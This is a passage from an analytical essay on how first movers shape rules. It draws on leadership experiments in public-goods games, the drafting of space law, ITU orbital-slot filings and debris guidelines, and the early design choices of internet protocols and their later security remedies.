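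Not all later experiments found this effect (Yu and Kocher, 2020), so pooled data are more informative. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined the individual decisions from 14 experiments that chose leaders at random. Members contributed 51 per cent of their money in groups with a leader and 38 per cent in groups without one. In the 11 experiments with both kinds of group, a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points. Leaders gave about 60 per cent and followers 48 per cent, and each extra token from a leader was associated with about 0.7 more from each follower. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, likewise found that followers gave about 79 per cent of what the leader gave.

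With Güth's payoffs, a leader whose example raises others' contributions still gains less than they do if they match only part of its increase. If the leader gives 10 more tokens and each of the three followers gives 7 more, the project receives 31 more tokens and pays everyone 12.4 more. After subtracting what they gave, the leader gains 2.4 and each follower gains 5.4. The leader would lose tokens if the followers matched less than half of its increase. In the broadcasting game, by contrast, the first mover does better than those who follow.

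A leader's example can also lower contributions, because followers imitate cautious leaders too. Others need to see the leader's choice before making their own. Rivas and Sutter found that groups whose leader contributed last did no better than groups without a leader. Gürerk and colleagues found that rewards and punishments raised contributions more than a leader's example did, and that adding an example to either did not raise them further.

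### What the laboratory leaves out

Andreoni's students earned an average of $36.10 for less than 75 minutes' work. There are hints that larger stakes make norms firmer. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, found that players who could react to each other continuously settled into more stable patterns when more money depended on the outcome. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day experiment in which a higher risk of collective loss produced stronger norms, which eroded less when the risk changed. Early rules may therefore be harder to shift outside the laboratory, but no experimenter can offer sums comparable to the value of a satellite slot or a mining claim.

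Conduct is also unusually easy to see in experiments. Players in Reuben and Riedl's experiment saw exactly what every other member had given, and Güth's followers saw what their leader gave. A company, however, can announce restraint and practise less than it claims without anyone finding out.

Everyone affected by these games was also a player. The experiments can therefore show how members of a group come to protect one another, but they offer almost no evidence on whether a group will protect outsiders.

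Finally, the players had almost no control over the rules. They could not lobby the experimenter or write their own habits into the instructions for later players. Andreoni's self-set penalty is a partial exception, but everyone had a say in it. Reuben and Riedl's data suggest how much such control would be worth. Based on average contributions and excluding the cost of punishment, a rich member's earnings were about 48 points per period when contributions were capped at 20 points and about 41 without the cap. Each poorer member earned about 28 with the cap and 34 without it. A rich first mover that could set this rule would have gained about seven points per period, and the other members would then have enforced equal contributions on its behalf.

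## Orbital slots and space debris

In the first decade of spaceflight, two governments owned nearly all the satellites and drafted most of the law governing them, whereas the volunteers in the laboratory could not change the rules of their game.

### How overflight became lawful

An aircraft needs permission to enter another country's airspace, because the 1944 Chicago Convention gives each state complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, nobody had settled whether a satellite needed permission too. The American government already hoped satellites would not, because it was planning to use them to photograph the Soviet Union. A 1955 policy paper for the National Security Council noted that a small scientific satellite would test the principle of "freedom of space". Van Eijk (2025), in *The exclusive making of space law*, reports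 that Washington also persuaded the president of the International Civil Aviation Organization to keep space off the organization's agenda. American officials feared the aviation body would "civilianise" space and endanger their spy satellites.

No government protested when Sputnik passed over its territory in 1957, which gave the United States a precedent for flying its own satellites over other countries. When the first American satellite followed in January 1958, the Soviet Union was in no position to object. Its 1962 draft of a UN declaration would have outlawed spying from orbit, but it dropped the clause in 1963, by which time it was flying spy satellites of its own.

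The custom of letting satellites fly over any country has served latecomers fairly well. A state that launches its first satellite tomorrow needs nobody's consent to fly over the United States or Russia. But in 1957 most states gave up a possible right to object to overflight in return for a freedom that only two governments could use at the time.

### The committee that drafted the treaty

The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space drafted a declaration of principles in 1963 and then the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Van Eijk checked the committee's reputation for inclusiveness against diplomatic records from 18 archives and found that most of the world had little chance to take part. Space lawyers often describe the committee as unusually inclusive because it was the first permanent UN body to adopt consensus decision-making.

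The two superpowers negotiated the committee's membership between themselves. It had 18 members in 1958, 24 in 1959 and 28 from December 1961, and did not grow again until 1974, when most of space law was complete. The United States and its allies said they chose members for scientific capacity, sometimes citing participation in the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58, although 80 per cent of UN members had taken part in it. Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone, which joined in 1961, all depended heavily on Western powers. Nigeria had been eager to join, but the Soviet Union apparently vetoed it less than 36 hours before the vote, and officials added Sierra Leone by hand to drafts already printed.

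Members also had trouble attending. Washington and Moscow set the timetable and sometimes moved sessions between New York and Geneva at a few weeks' notice. Chad's ambassador to the United States also represented his country on the committee and both its subcommittees. Racial segregation made it hard for African embassies to employ more staff, since in 1961 only about 5 per cent of the homes for rent in Washington were open to Black diplomats. Chad spoke twice in the decade and missed the 1966 sessions on the treaty. Absence mattered because the chair declared consensus unless somebody in the room objected.

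The superpowers agreed the main texts in secret and then showed them to their allies, while India, Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone first saw drafts in committee. The *New York Times* printed the finished text of the 1967 treaty four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy. India was the most persistent critic. It wanted to demilitarise space completely and to require states to take precautions against polluting the Earth's environment and other celestial bodies. The United States wanted to keep military reconnaissance lawful and to limit discussion of the environment after its high-altitude nuclear tests and Project West Ford, an experiment that put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit. The two superpowers left environmental protection out of the 1963 declaration, and the 1967 treaty contains only a loose duty to avoid harmful contamination.

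The evidence that the governments excluded others on purpose is strong, because van Eijk relies largely on their own cables. It is harder to say what a fairer process would have produced. Many former colonies wanted the treaty's ban on claiming sovereignty in space. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, wrote a complete alternative treaty in 1966, but a Lebanese colleague talked him out of submitting it, and the text has never surfaced.

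### The queue for geostationary orbit

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in one day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it permanently. This is possible in only one ring around the planet. Radio interference, rather than physical space, limits how many satellites fit in the ring, where one degree of longitude spans about 736 kilometres. Two satellites that use the same frequencies to serve the same region generally need to be about two degrees apart, which leaves 180 places. Satellites that use different frequencies or serve different continents can sit closer together.

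The Outer Space Treaty forbids anyone from owning an orbital slot, but a state can get priority over later users through a four-stage procedure at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that coordinates radio use. Companies need a government to file for them.

1. **Filing.** A government sends the ITU the planned position, frequencies, coverage and power of a satellite network, and the ITU publishes them. The date on which the ITU receives the request for coordination fixes the network's place in the queue.
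2. **Coordination.** The government must seek agreement from every government with an earlier filing that the new network might disturb. One common test is whether the newcomer would raise the noise in the earlier network's receivers by more than 6 per cent. If so, the engineers negotiate, and the newcomer may have to reduce its power, reshape its beam or choose another position.
3. **Recording.** The ITU checks the result and enters the frequencies in its Master International Frequency Register. A government that failed to reach an agreement can still obtain an entry in some cases, but it must stop any harmful interference with the earlier network and cannot demand protection in return.
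4. **Bringing into use.** The government has seven years from filing to put a working satellite in place. For a geostationary network, the satellite must stay there for 90 days. If the government misses the deadline, the ITU cancels the filing and the place in the queue is lost.

When two satellite networks clash, at least one operator has to adjust, and changing a design is far cheaper than changing a satellite already in orbit. This is a good reason to favour whoever launched first, but a weaker reason to favour whoever filed first, since a filing may describe a satellite that nobody has begun to build. *The International Telecommunication Union* (Lyall, 1994) reports that states agreed after the Second World War to protect earlier entries for ground stations, and later extended the practice to space. The ITU cannot force anyone to comply. States mostly comply because an operator that ignores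 the register will suffer interference as well as cause it.

### What latecomers paid

The first commercial satellites used the C-band, at roughly 4 and 6 gigahertz, where rain has little effect. As it filled up, newcomers had to consider the Ku-band, at roughly 11 to 14 gigahertz, where rain weakens the signal. Levin collected estimates of the extra cost in the mid-1980s. In principle, a Ku-band satellite needed six times the power and could cost six times as much. Better signal processing might bring this down to three times, and accepting a signal that worked 99.7 instead of 99.9 per cent of the time might bring it down to two. The lower standard would mean about 26 hours of lost service a year instead of 9, and many of the countries concerned are in the rainy tropics.

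The figures for real satellites were lower and inconsistent. Four American Ku-band satellites cost an average of $930,000 a year per transponder, the unit that receives a channel and sends it back to Earth, while 25 C-band satellites cost $386,000. Another analyst's figures implied a penalty of at most 30 per cent. Latecomers also paid the cost of coordinating with existing users.

Waiting also had advantages. The real cost of a transponder-year on satellites run by INTELSAT, the intergovernmental body that carried most international traffic, fell from about $12.5 million in 1965 to $440,000 in 1986, so a country that entered late in a worse band paid far less than the pioneers had. Levin replied that users should be compared at the same date, since early entrants also benefited from cheaper technology and still had the better frequencies. He had designed statistical tests of the handicap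 but had not yet run them. His evidence supports the claim that late entrants faced a penalty, though probably one well below the sixfold figure.

In 1982, several developing countries proposed at a UN conference that rich states should move to the higher bands and leave the C-band to newcomers. They withdrew the proposal after states that had already invested in C-band satellites resisted it, much as one would expect from Krasner's account of radio rules.

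### Objections from the equator and reserved places

In the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976, a group of equatorial countries including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya had already gone further and claimed sovereignty over the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity, that the Outer Space Treaty does not define outer space, and that the orbit was therefore one of their natural resources. By their account, anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there would need their consent.

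No launching state accepted this. The objection also came too late to exempt the equatorial countries from the custom, because by 1976 states had been treating orbits as free for nearly two decades. The equatorial countries also had no practical way to remove satellites or keep them out. They gained a small concession in 1982, when ITU members agreed that equitable access should take account of "the geographical situation of particular countries".

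Reserving places in advance was more successful, because developing countries held a majority in the ITU, where each state has one vote. A 1977 conference drew up a plan for television satellites in most of the world outside the Americas, and a 1983 conference drew up one for the Americas. A third conference, held in two sessions in 1985 and 1988, gave every member at least one geostationary position for ordinary communications, with 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction.

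The existing users gave up little. The 1988 plan covered frequency bands that they had barely begun to use, and Lyall notes that others could occupy the reserved places until their holders needed them. First come, first served still applied elsewhere in the orbit. Some states had also filed for networks in the planned bands during the negotiations, and the Aerospace Corporation's (2021) list of the conference's resolutions includes a separate one on networks filed between August 1985 and October 1988. A reserved place is of little use to a country that cannot pay for a satellite, though it prevents others from using up the whole orbit before that country is ready.

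### Tonga's sixteen slots

Tonga, a small Pacific kingdom with no satellites, joined the queue for orbital slots in order to rent them out. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (Van Fossen, 1999) traces the idea to Mats Nilson, an American former chief strategic planner at INTELSAT, who had noticed that INTELSAT was not claiming positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region. Filing cost nothing, and a government did not have to show that it could pay for a satellite. Nilson persuaded the king to file, and a company called Tongasat, chaired by the king's daughter, planned to rent out each slot for about $2 million a year.

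Accounts differ on how many slots Tonga claimed. Van Fossen writes that it registered sixteen on 23 March 1990 and agreed in June 1991 to keep six. Lyall writes that it filed for 31 in 1992 and then reduced its claim to six. Sixteen is the better figure, because Lyall dates the filing after the settlement it led to. Tonga soon added three more slots, and its total of nine made it the sixth-largest holder, behind the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

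Tonga is close to an example of a weak first mover getting its way. It had no rockets, no satellites and almost no money, yet it kept six orbital positions because it had filed for them before anyone else. But it gave up ten others after INTELSAT and several of its member states protested, so power also mattered. Van Fossen found that Tonga's orbital slot venture benefited members of the ruling elite and contributed little to the country's development.

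Other states tested how firm the claims were. In January 1993, Indonesia moved a satellite into one of Tonga's slots, arguing that the assignment was unlawful, and the two countries settled the dispute that November. In 1994, a Hong Kong company backed by the Chinese government placed a satellite one degree from a Japanese satellite and another in a Tongan slot, without going through the ITU. Lyall saw such cases as a threat to the whole system, because countries without rockets feared this kind of unilateral action.

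After Tonga's first customers, companies continued to pay countries to file for satellites on their behalf. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that Gibraltar, Papua New Guinea and Bermuda had also made such filings. De Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network* (2023) reported that SpaceX, the world's largest satellite operator, had filed through Tonga too.

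### Rules against paper satellites

A "paper satellite" is a filing that reserves an orbit and frequencies without a real plan to use them. Governments file more requests than they need partly because they expect some to fail. Each speculative filing gives later applicants another network to coordinate with, which slows the queue for everyone.

The ITU (1998) described two remedies that states had debated the year before. States adopted the first, which requires a government to name the satellite's manufacturer, operator and launch company, and to give the delivery and launch dates in the contracts. If it does not, the ITU removes the filing. States postponed the second, a financial remedy that included a deposit the ITU would return once the satellite was in service. Several delegations doubted that the conference had the authority to impose the financial remedy.

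Five years after the first remedy, the ITU's *Scrambling for Space in Space* (2002) still reported a backlog of 1,200 satellites, with 400 to 500 new requests arriving each year. States had agreed in 1998 to charge processing fees, but some developing countries argued that fees violated their right to equal access. They had a point, because a fee that a large operator could easily afford could still deter a poor government with a genuine plan.

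Even Tonga complained about abuse. In a submission to an ITU working group, it pointed out that a government could jump the queue by announcing one position at the first stage and requesting a very different one at the next. Tonga wanted the ITU to treat a large change as a new filing.

### A million satellites

Most new satellites go into low Earth orbit, below 2,000 kilometres. They circle the planet in about 90 minutes to two hours, so a company needs hundreds or thousands of them to cover the Earth continuously. For years, launching a single satellite could be enough to secure a filing for a whole constellation. In 2019, ITU members agreed on deployment milestones for the main frequency bands that these constellations use. Operators still have seven years from filing to launch their first satellite. After that period ends, they have two years to deploy 10 per cent of the constellation,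 five years to deploy half and seven years to deploy all of it. An operator that misses the 10 per cent milestone must limit its constellation to ten times the number of satellites it has launched, and one that misses the halfway milestone must limit it to twice that number.

Filings have continued to grow. Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021. Chinese organisations have filed for about 244,000, including two constellations of 96,714 each in the last days of 2025. To keep one of those constellations at full size, its operator will need about 9,700 satellites in orbit nine years after filing. If it has only 5,000, the ITU will cut the constellation to 50,000. Speculators lose little by filing for too many satellites, because the milestones reduce an excessive claim without penalising it. Later applicants have to plan around the original claim for nine years.

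The United States used to screen such claims through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites and generally passed on filings to the ITU only for companies that had applied for a licence. In *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), adopted in July, the FCC announced that it would accept ITU filings without a licence application, because foreign governments commonly do so. It kept a $10 million bond only for operators of non-geostationary systems that choose to join a group of applicants with defined rights to share spectrum. According to DLA Piper (2026), the commission had also proposed to drop the five-year deadline for launching geostationary satellites, but kept it for fear of tying up slots.

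On 25 November 2026, the FCC authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million Starmind satellites, which will serve as orbital data centres. As Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These deadlines follow the ITU's pattern exactly. SpaceX already has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). At least eight other companies plan orbital data centres, but only SpaceX has FCC approval.

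The ITU's queue has limited force here because it governs radio frequencies, not physical space in low orbit. Starmind's satellites will mostly communicate by laser, which needs no ITU filing, and SpaceX told the FCC that they would use Ka-band radio links only as a limited backup. A company that fills a band of altitudes still obliges others to steer around its satellites, which gives it something close to priority. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that domestic licensing alone should not settle decisions with worldwide consequences.

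### How space agencies came to write rules on debris

Debris differs from interference because it persists. Air resistance usually brings down objects orbiting below about 600 kilometres within several years. At 800 kilometres they can stay up for centuries, and above 1,000 kilometres for a thousand years or more. In low orbit, two objects can collide at around 10 kilometres per second, so a one-centimetre fragment can wreck a satellite. In 1978, NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais calculated that collisions could eventually create fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them.

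Space agencies had practical reasons to heed warnings about debris. Upper stages of American Delta rockets had been blowing up in orbit with fuel still in their tanks, and in the early 1980s NASA had the manufacturer start burning off the leftover fuel. In November 1986, the upper stage of a European Ariane rocket exploded into hundreds of pieces. Ten years later, one of those pieces struck the French satellite Cerise.

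NASA issued the first comprehensive guidelines on space debris in 1995. They called for operators to prevent explosions, limit the release of loose parts and remove dead satellites from busy orbits. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, which NASA and the European, Russian and Japanese space agencies founded in 1993, adopted similar guidelines in 2002. The UN's space committee based its own version on the 2002 guidelines, and the General Assembly endorsed it in 2007.

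| Year | Adopted by | Time allowed in low orbit after the mission | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NASA | 25 years | Agency standard |
| 2002 | Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee | 25 years | Voluntary |
| 2007 | UN General Assembly | No figure | Voluntary |
| 2022 | FCC | 5 years | Binding on US-licensed satellites and foreign ones serving the US market |

The 25-year limit was a compromise between fuel use and collision risk. Bringing a satellite down directly from 800 kilometres requires slowing it by about 200 metres per second. Lowering one side of its orbit so that air resistance brings it down within 25 years requires less than half that change in speed. Operators cannot use the fuel they set aside for disposal to keep the satellite working.

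Geostationary satellites are too high for this, so operators push them outwards into a "graveyard" orbit. The 2002 guidelines set the minimum rise at 235 km + 1,000 × C × A/m, where A/m is the satellite's area divided by its mass, in square metres per kilogram, and C measures how strongly sunlight pushes on it. For a satellite with C of 1.5 and A/m of 0.04, the minimum is 295 km. The manoeuvre requires a velocity change of about 11 metres per second, which uses nearly three months' worth of the fuel that keeps a satellite in its slot.

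The FCC moved first in shortening the deorbit limit for low orbits. SatNews (2022) reported that it had adopted a five-year rule, and that more than 4,800 satellites were operating at the end of 2021. SpaceNews reported that NASA was still leading a review of the 25-year limit in the US government's guidelines. NASA's debris office had estimated that a five-year limit would reduce debris by only about 10 per cent over 200 years. The FCC's rule took effect in 2024 and applies to satellites but not to the rocket stages that launch them, which another agency licenses.

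### How far operators comply

In 2021, NASA's inspector general reported that worldwide compliance with the 25-year limit had been only 20 to 30 per cent over the previous decade, compared with the 90 per cent needed to slow the growth of debris in low orbit. By the mid-2020s, though, the European Space Agency was reporting that about 90 per cent of rocket stages met the 25-year limit and about 80 per cent met a five-year limit. In the geostationary ring, at least 85 per cent of operators each year in the 2010s tried to follow the guidelines, and between 60 and 90 per cent succeeded.

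These compliance figures rise when companies choose lower orbits, whether or not they get better at disposal. A satellite at 400 kilometres complies even if it breaks down on its first day, because air drag will bring it back. Lower orbits still improve safety. KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX began lowering all its Starlink internet satellites from about 550 to 480 kilometres that year.

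The high rate in the geostationary ring fits the river model, in which people limit a harm to the extent that they suffer from it themselves. A dead satellite left there drifts back and forth past its owner's other satellites and those of neighbouring operators. There are few operators, they expect to be there for decades, and ground telescopes can reveal who has left a satellite behind. In low orbit, a small operator whose only satellite has failed has much less to lose by leaving it there.

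### Whom the guidelines protected

The debris guidelines were protective in the sense that the agencies that made them gave up fuel, payload and some of their satellites' working life to protect others as well as themselves. Anyone who later flew through the same orbits benefited, including states that had no space programme in 1995. The agencies would probably have wanted the same rule had they been latecomers, perhaps more so, because latecomers inherit the debris others have left.

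But latecomers also had to deal with debris they had not created. The Soviet Union and the United States had been leaving rocket stages in orbit for decades before they asked anyone to remove theirs, and the guidelines created no duty to clean up old debris. Developing countries in the UN committee have argued that the states responsible for most of the existing debris should do more, and that new space programmes should not bear undue costs.

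Armed forces also ignored the guidelines to test weapons. China's space agency was a member of the inter-agency committee when the committee adopted the 2002 guidelines, which discourage the deliberate destruction of satellites. In January 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and about 2,850 trackable pieces were still in orbit fifteen years later. Japan's prime minister called the test a breach of the Outer Space Treaty, and China did not claim a right to create lasting debris. Later tests were more careful for a while. The United States destroyed a failing satellite at a very low altitude in 2008, and China flew a missile close to geostationary height in 2013 without trying to hit anything. Then in November 2021, Russia destroyed an old satellite, creating well over a thousand more fragments. The following year, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution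 calling for a stop to such tests, and China and Russia voted against it.

Another difficulty is that the guidelines limit the debris from each satellite but not the number of satellites. If SpaceX launched its full million and each worked for five years, it would have to dispose of 200,000 a year. The 90 per cent success rate long treated as the goal would leave 20,000 dead satellites behind every year, nearly twice as many satellites as SpaceX has in orbit now. Even a 99 per cent rate would leave 2,000. However, SpaceX must still give the FCC a debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometres, which is an extra hurdle for four of the six proposed altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the July rules also require operators to share tracking data.

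People who do not operate satellites have had the least protection. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space sustainability, asked the FCC to assess how so many re-entering satellites would affect the atmosphere. The American Astronomical Society asked it to protect telescopes from light reflected by satellites. Smith reports that the commission considered both matters outside its jurisdiction, and the astronomers replied that no other licensing agency could address them.

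## Internet protocols

A small group of engineers wrote the rules for how computers exchange data. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid them to connect its own networks, and almost every network in the world now follows their rules. No treaty has ever set such rules, although governments agreed a treaty for outer space within ten years of the first satellite.

### What TCP/IP does

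Under the Internet Protocol (IP), a sending computer splits its message into packets and labels each one with the destination's numerical address. Routers, the machines that join one network to another, read the address and pass the packet a step closer to its destination. They don't track which packets belong together, so two packets from the same email can take different routes, arrive in the wrong order or disappear. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the sending and receiving computers, deals with these faults. The sender numbers its data, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender resends any data not acknowledged.

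Internet protocols let the networks between hosts be very simple. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) describes the original goal as connecting the ARPANET, DARPA's first network, to a radio network. David Clark, who led the design work for much of the 1980s, considered a network good enough to join if it lost one packet in a hundred, though not one in ten. Latecomers could therefore join without rebuilding their networks.

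### How TCP/IP beat OSI

In the late 1970s the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to the internet's protocols. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes OSI's architects as a dedicated group of computer industry representatives who planned a comprehensive set of networking standards. Most governments preferred OSI. *Untold Internet* (Internet Hall of Fame, 2015) states that almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. The US government also backed OSI, at least on paper. From August 1990 until 1995, it required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought new network equipment.

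By 1990, TCP/IP had a long head start. DARPA had paid for its development, so the engineers could test and revise it for years without having to sell it. The Defense Department made it the military standard in 1982, and on 1 January 1983 the ARPANET stopped carrying the older protocol that its few hundred computers had been using. Its managers had switched the old protocol off for a day in mid-1982, and for two days that autumn, to warn sites that had not yet converted. Some sites still needed several more months. The switch worked because one agency controlled the whole network.

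The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, then spread TCP/IP beyond the military. It paid for CSNET, a network for computer science departments, and in 1985 it chose TCP/IP for NSFNET, which connected universities to its supercomputer centres. A university that wanted to use the supercomputers over the network had to adopt the protocol. DARPA also paid programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, to build TCP/IP into their version of the Unix operating system, which they released in 1983. Universities could get this version cheaply, and companies such as Sun built workstations on it. In 1989 Berkeley released the networking code separately for anyone to copy.

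OSI's committees had to satisfy telephone companies and computer makers, who disagreed about whether a network should set up a connection before sending data. The committees put both methods into the standards, and equipment using one could not communicate directly with equipment using the other. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a post to an internet history mailing list, gave more weight to TCP/IP's lead in users than to such committee troubles. People join a network to communicate, and a bigger network gives them more people to communicate with.

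In Arthur's adoption model, an early lead like this arises by chance, but TCP/IP's lead came from American government funding. The government's later rule requiring agencies to buy OSI products had little effect, as the model would predict for a late intervention. The comparison is loose, though, because agencies could obtain waivers and kept buying TCP/IP as well.

### Rough consensus, and who had a say

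Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has written most of the internet's technical standards, which are voluntary. The IETF has no formal members, and anyone can post a draft or join a working group's mailing list. The chair of a working group decides whether it has reached rough consensus, meaning that the group has considered the objections and most people are satisfied with the answers. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. A steering group then invites comments from the whole IETF before it approves the text. To reach the highest grade, a standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together.

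Clark gave this procedure its slogan in July 1992. A month earlier the Internet Activities Board, a small senior body that chose its own members, had picked an OSI protocol as the basis for a new version of IP. Engineers at the next IETF meeting were furious. Clark, who had once chaired the board, told them that they rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Dave Crocker, who sat on the steering group at the time, argues in *OSI* (Crocker, 2013), another post to the same list, that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning an open comparison, and that the engineers objected because the board chose it before they had finished evaluating the candidates. The board dropped its choice and lost the power to approve standards.

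On a generous reading, these norms were public-spirited. The engineers published their documents free of charge and let anyone comment, while the OSI committees' parent body sold copies of its standards. A company that entered in 1995 could use the protocols on the same terms as one that had entered in 1985.

Historians have also described the internet's designers as a small group of insiders who answered to a single sponsor. Russell (2014) titled his chapter on them *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's argument that OSI's process was in an important sense more open, since the internet's designers had only the Defense Department to satisfy. A review of Russell's book, *Open Standards and the Digital Age*, called it ironic that engineers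 cheered Clark's slogan after such a history.

The dates support the historians' account of the basic design. The engineers had settled TCP and IP by 1981, five years before the IETF first met, so rough consensus can explain later additions but not the design itself. Latecomers had a formal say in OSI, but few people ended up using it. They also had a good deal of say over the internet, but only after the engineers had made the choices that were hardest to reverse.

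### What the designers ranked first

Clark listed seven goals for the design, in order of importance:

1. Keep communication going when networks or routers fail.
2. Support several types of communication service.
3. Accommodate many kinds of network.
4. Let different organisations manage their own parts.
5. Be cost-effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a computer.
7. Make it possible to account for the resources people use.

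He wrote that a different order of goals would have produced an entirely different network. Survival came first because the customer was military, and accounting came last because an army at war cares more about getting resources into use than about who pays for them. Designers working for commercial customers would have swapped those two goals.

Clark's list of design goals does not include the word "security", an omission he called "somewhat odd" in comments he added in 2013. Even his account of the first goal did not suggest that somebody might cause a failure on purpose. When he drew up requirements for a new network around 2008, he listed security first. He also observed that the original design depended on the computers at each end behaving properly and offered few ways to restrain one that did not. The engineers had tolerated this because early experiments involved only a few versions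 of the software, which they could control.

Clark could not reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking, so the list is only weak evidence that they did not care about security. Vint Cerf, who designed TCP with Robert Kahn, has recalled working with the National Security Agency in the 1970s on an encrypted version. He could not share the technology it relied on with his colleagues because it was classified. The customer wanted security for its own use but would not release the technology for general use.

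### Four billion addresses

IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. In the mid-1970s some engineers proposed addresses of variable length. According to Clark, the others rejected the idea because routers of the time would have struggled to read such addresses at their full speed of about 1.5 megabits a second. He later judged that variable lengths would have served the internet much better.

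Jon Postel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, kept the list of who held which addresses. Under the 1981 scheme, blocks came in three sizes, for about 16.8 million, 65,534 or 254 computers. A university with 300 computers needed the middle size and would use less than half a per cent of it. Blocks were free, and the largest went mostly to American institutions already involved in the network, including the Defense Department, MIT, IBM, Ford and Hewlett-Packard.

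The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. That year Microsoft paid $7.5 million for 666,624 addresses from the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel, or $11.25 each. MIT announced in 2017 that it had never used 14 million of its addresses and would sell about 8 million. Amazon bought many of them. At the Nortel price, 8 million addresses would have sold for $90 million. A new internet provider in Europe now joins a waiting list for a block of 256.

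There is little sign that anyone planned this. Addresses had no market value when Postel and his colleagues gave them away, and handing them out generously helped a network that few people had joined. But the early holders kept a windfall that latecomers paid for. The engineers set no deadline for using the early address blocks, whereas a government loses its claim to an orbital position if it launches nothing for seven years. The holders had also signed no contract that would have let a registry take the blocks back.

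### Routes on trust

Tens of thousands of separately run networks make up the internet, and they find one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which engineers introduced in 1989. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. BGP has no way to check whether a network is entitled to announce a block. Operators in 1989 often knew one another, and the lack of a check made it easy for them to join without central permission.

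On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to some of YouTube's addresses. Its provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. Routers prefer the route that covers the smallest block of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's block was smaller than YouTube's, so YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours (IPinfo, *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, 2026).

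### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It exploited flaws in the mail and user-lookup software that came with Berkeley's Unix, guessed weak passwords, and used a feature that let people log in without a password from trusted machines. The cheap code that had helped TCP/IP become the standard had also spread the same flaws to thousands of sites. The program kept reinfecting machines until they were too busy to work. By a rough estimate at the time, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

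DARPA responded within weeks by funding an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of security flaws, helped victims and published warnings. The centre could not force companies to fix their software. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board issued a two-page statement, *Ethics and the Internet*, as RFC 1087 in the engineers' public document series. The board called it unethical to seek unauthorised access, disrupt the network, waste its resources, destroy the integrity of data or invade users' privacy. It promised to look for technical ways to make the network more resistant to disruption, but concluded that users were ultimately responsible for the internet's health.

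RFC 1087 was a norm against harming others, but it placed nearly all of the burden on users and required nothing of the people who wrote the software or ran the networks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 was binding, and a court convicted Morris under it in 1990 and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. The Act punished intruders but set no minimum standard for the systems they broke into. Diplomats did not take up the separate problem of governments breaking into foreign networks until much later.

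### What it cost to add safety later

Engineers did eventually design remedies for false routes, the shortage of addresses and unprotected web traffic. The table gives IPinfo's figure for signed routes, Google's own count of its users from *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026), and the share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

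| Remedy | Available since | Adoption | What an adopter gains by acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records of who may announce a route | 2011 | 70.3% of address blocks (September 2026) | Protection only where other operators check the records |
| IPv6, with 128-bit addresses | 1998 | 50.1% of Google's users (28 March 2026) | More addresses, but it must still reach the old internet |
| Web encryption (HTTPS) | 1995 | 95–99% of page visits since about 2020 | Immediate protection for its own visitors |

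Signed records let the holder of an address block name the networks that may announce it, and operators can then reject any announcement that conflicts with the record. Signing is mostly easy, but rejecting a route is riskier because it also cuts the operator's customers off from the route's destination. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) estimates that harmless errors cause about 79 per cent of failing routes on a typical day. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that one misconfigured record took North Korea's small internet offline. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, reports that in February 2026, 60.3 per cent of routes had valid records, but only 26.6 per cent of the registry's measuring points were on networks that support the check.

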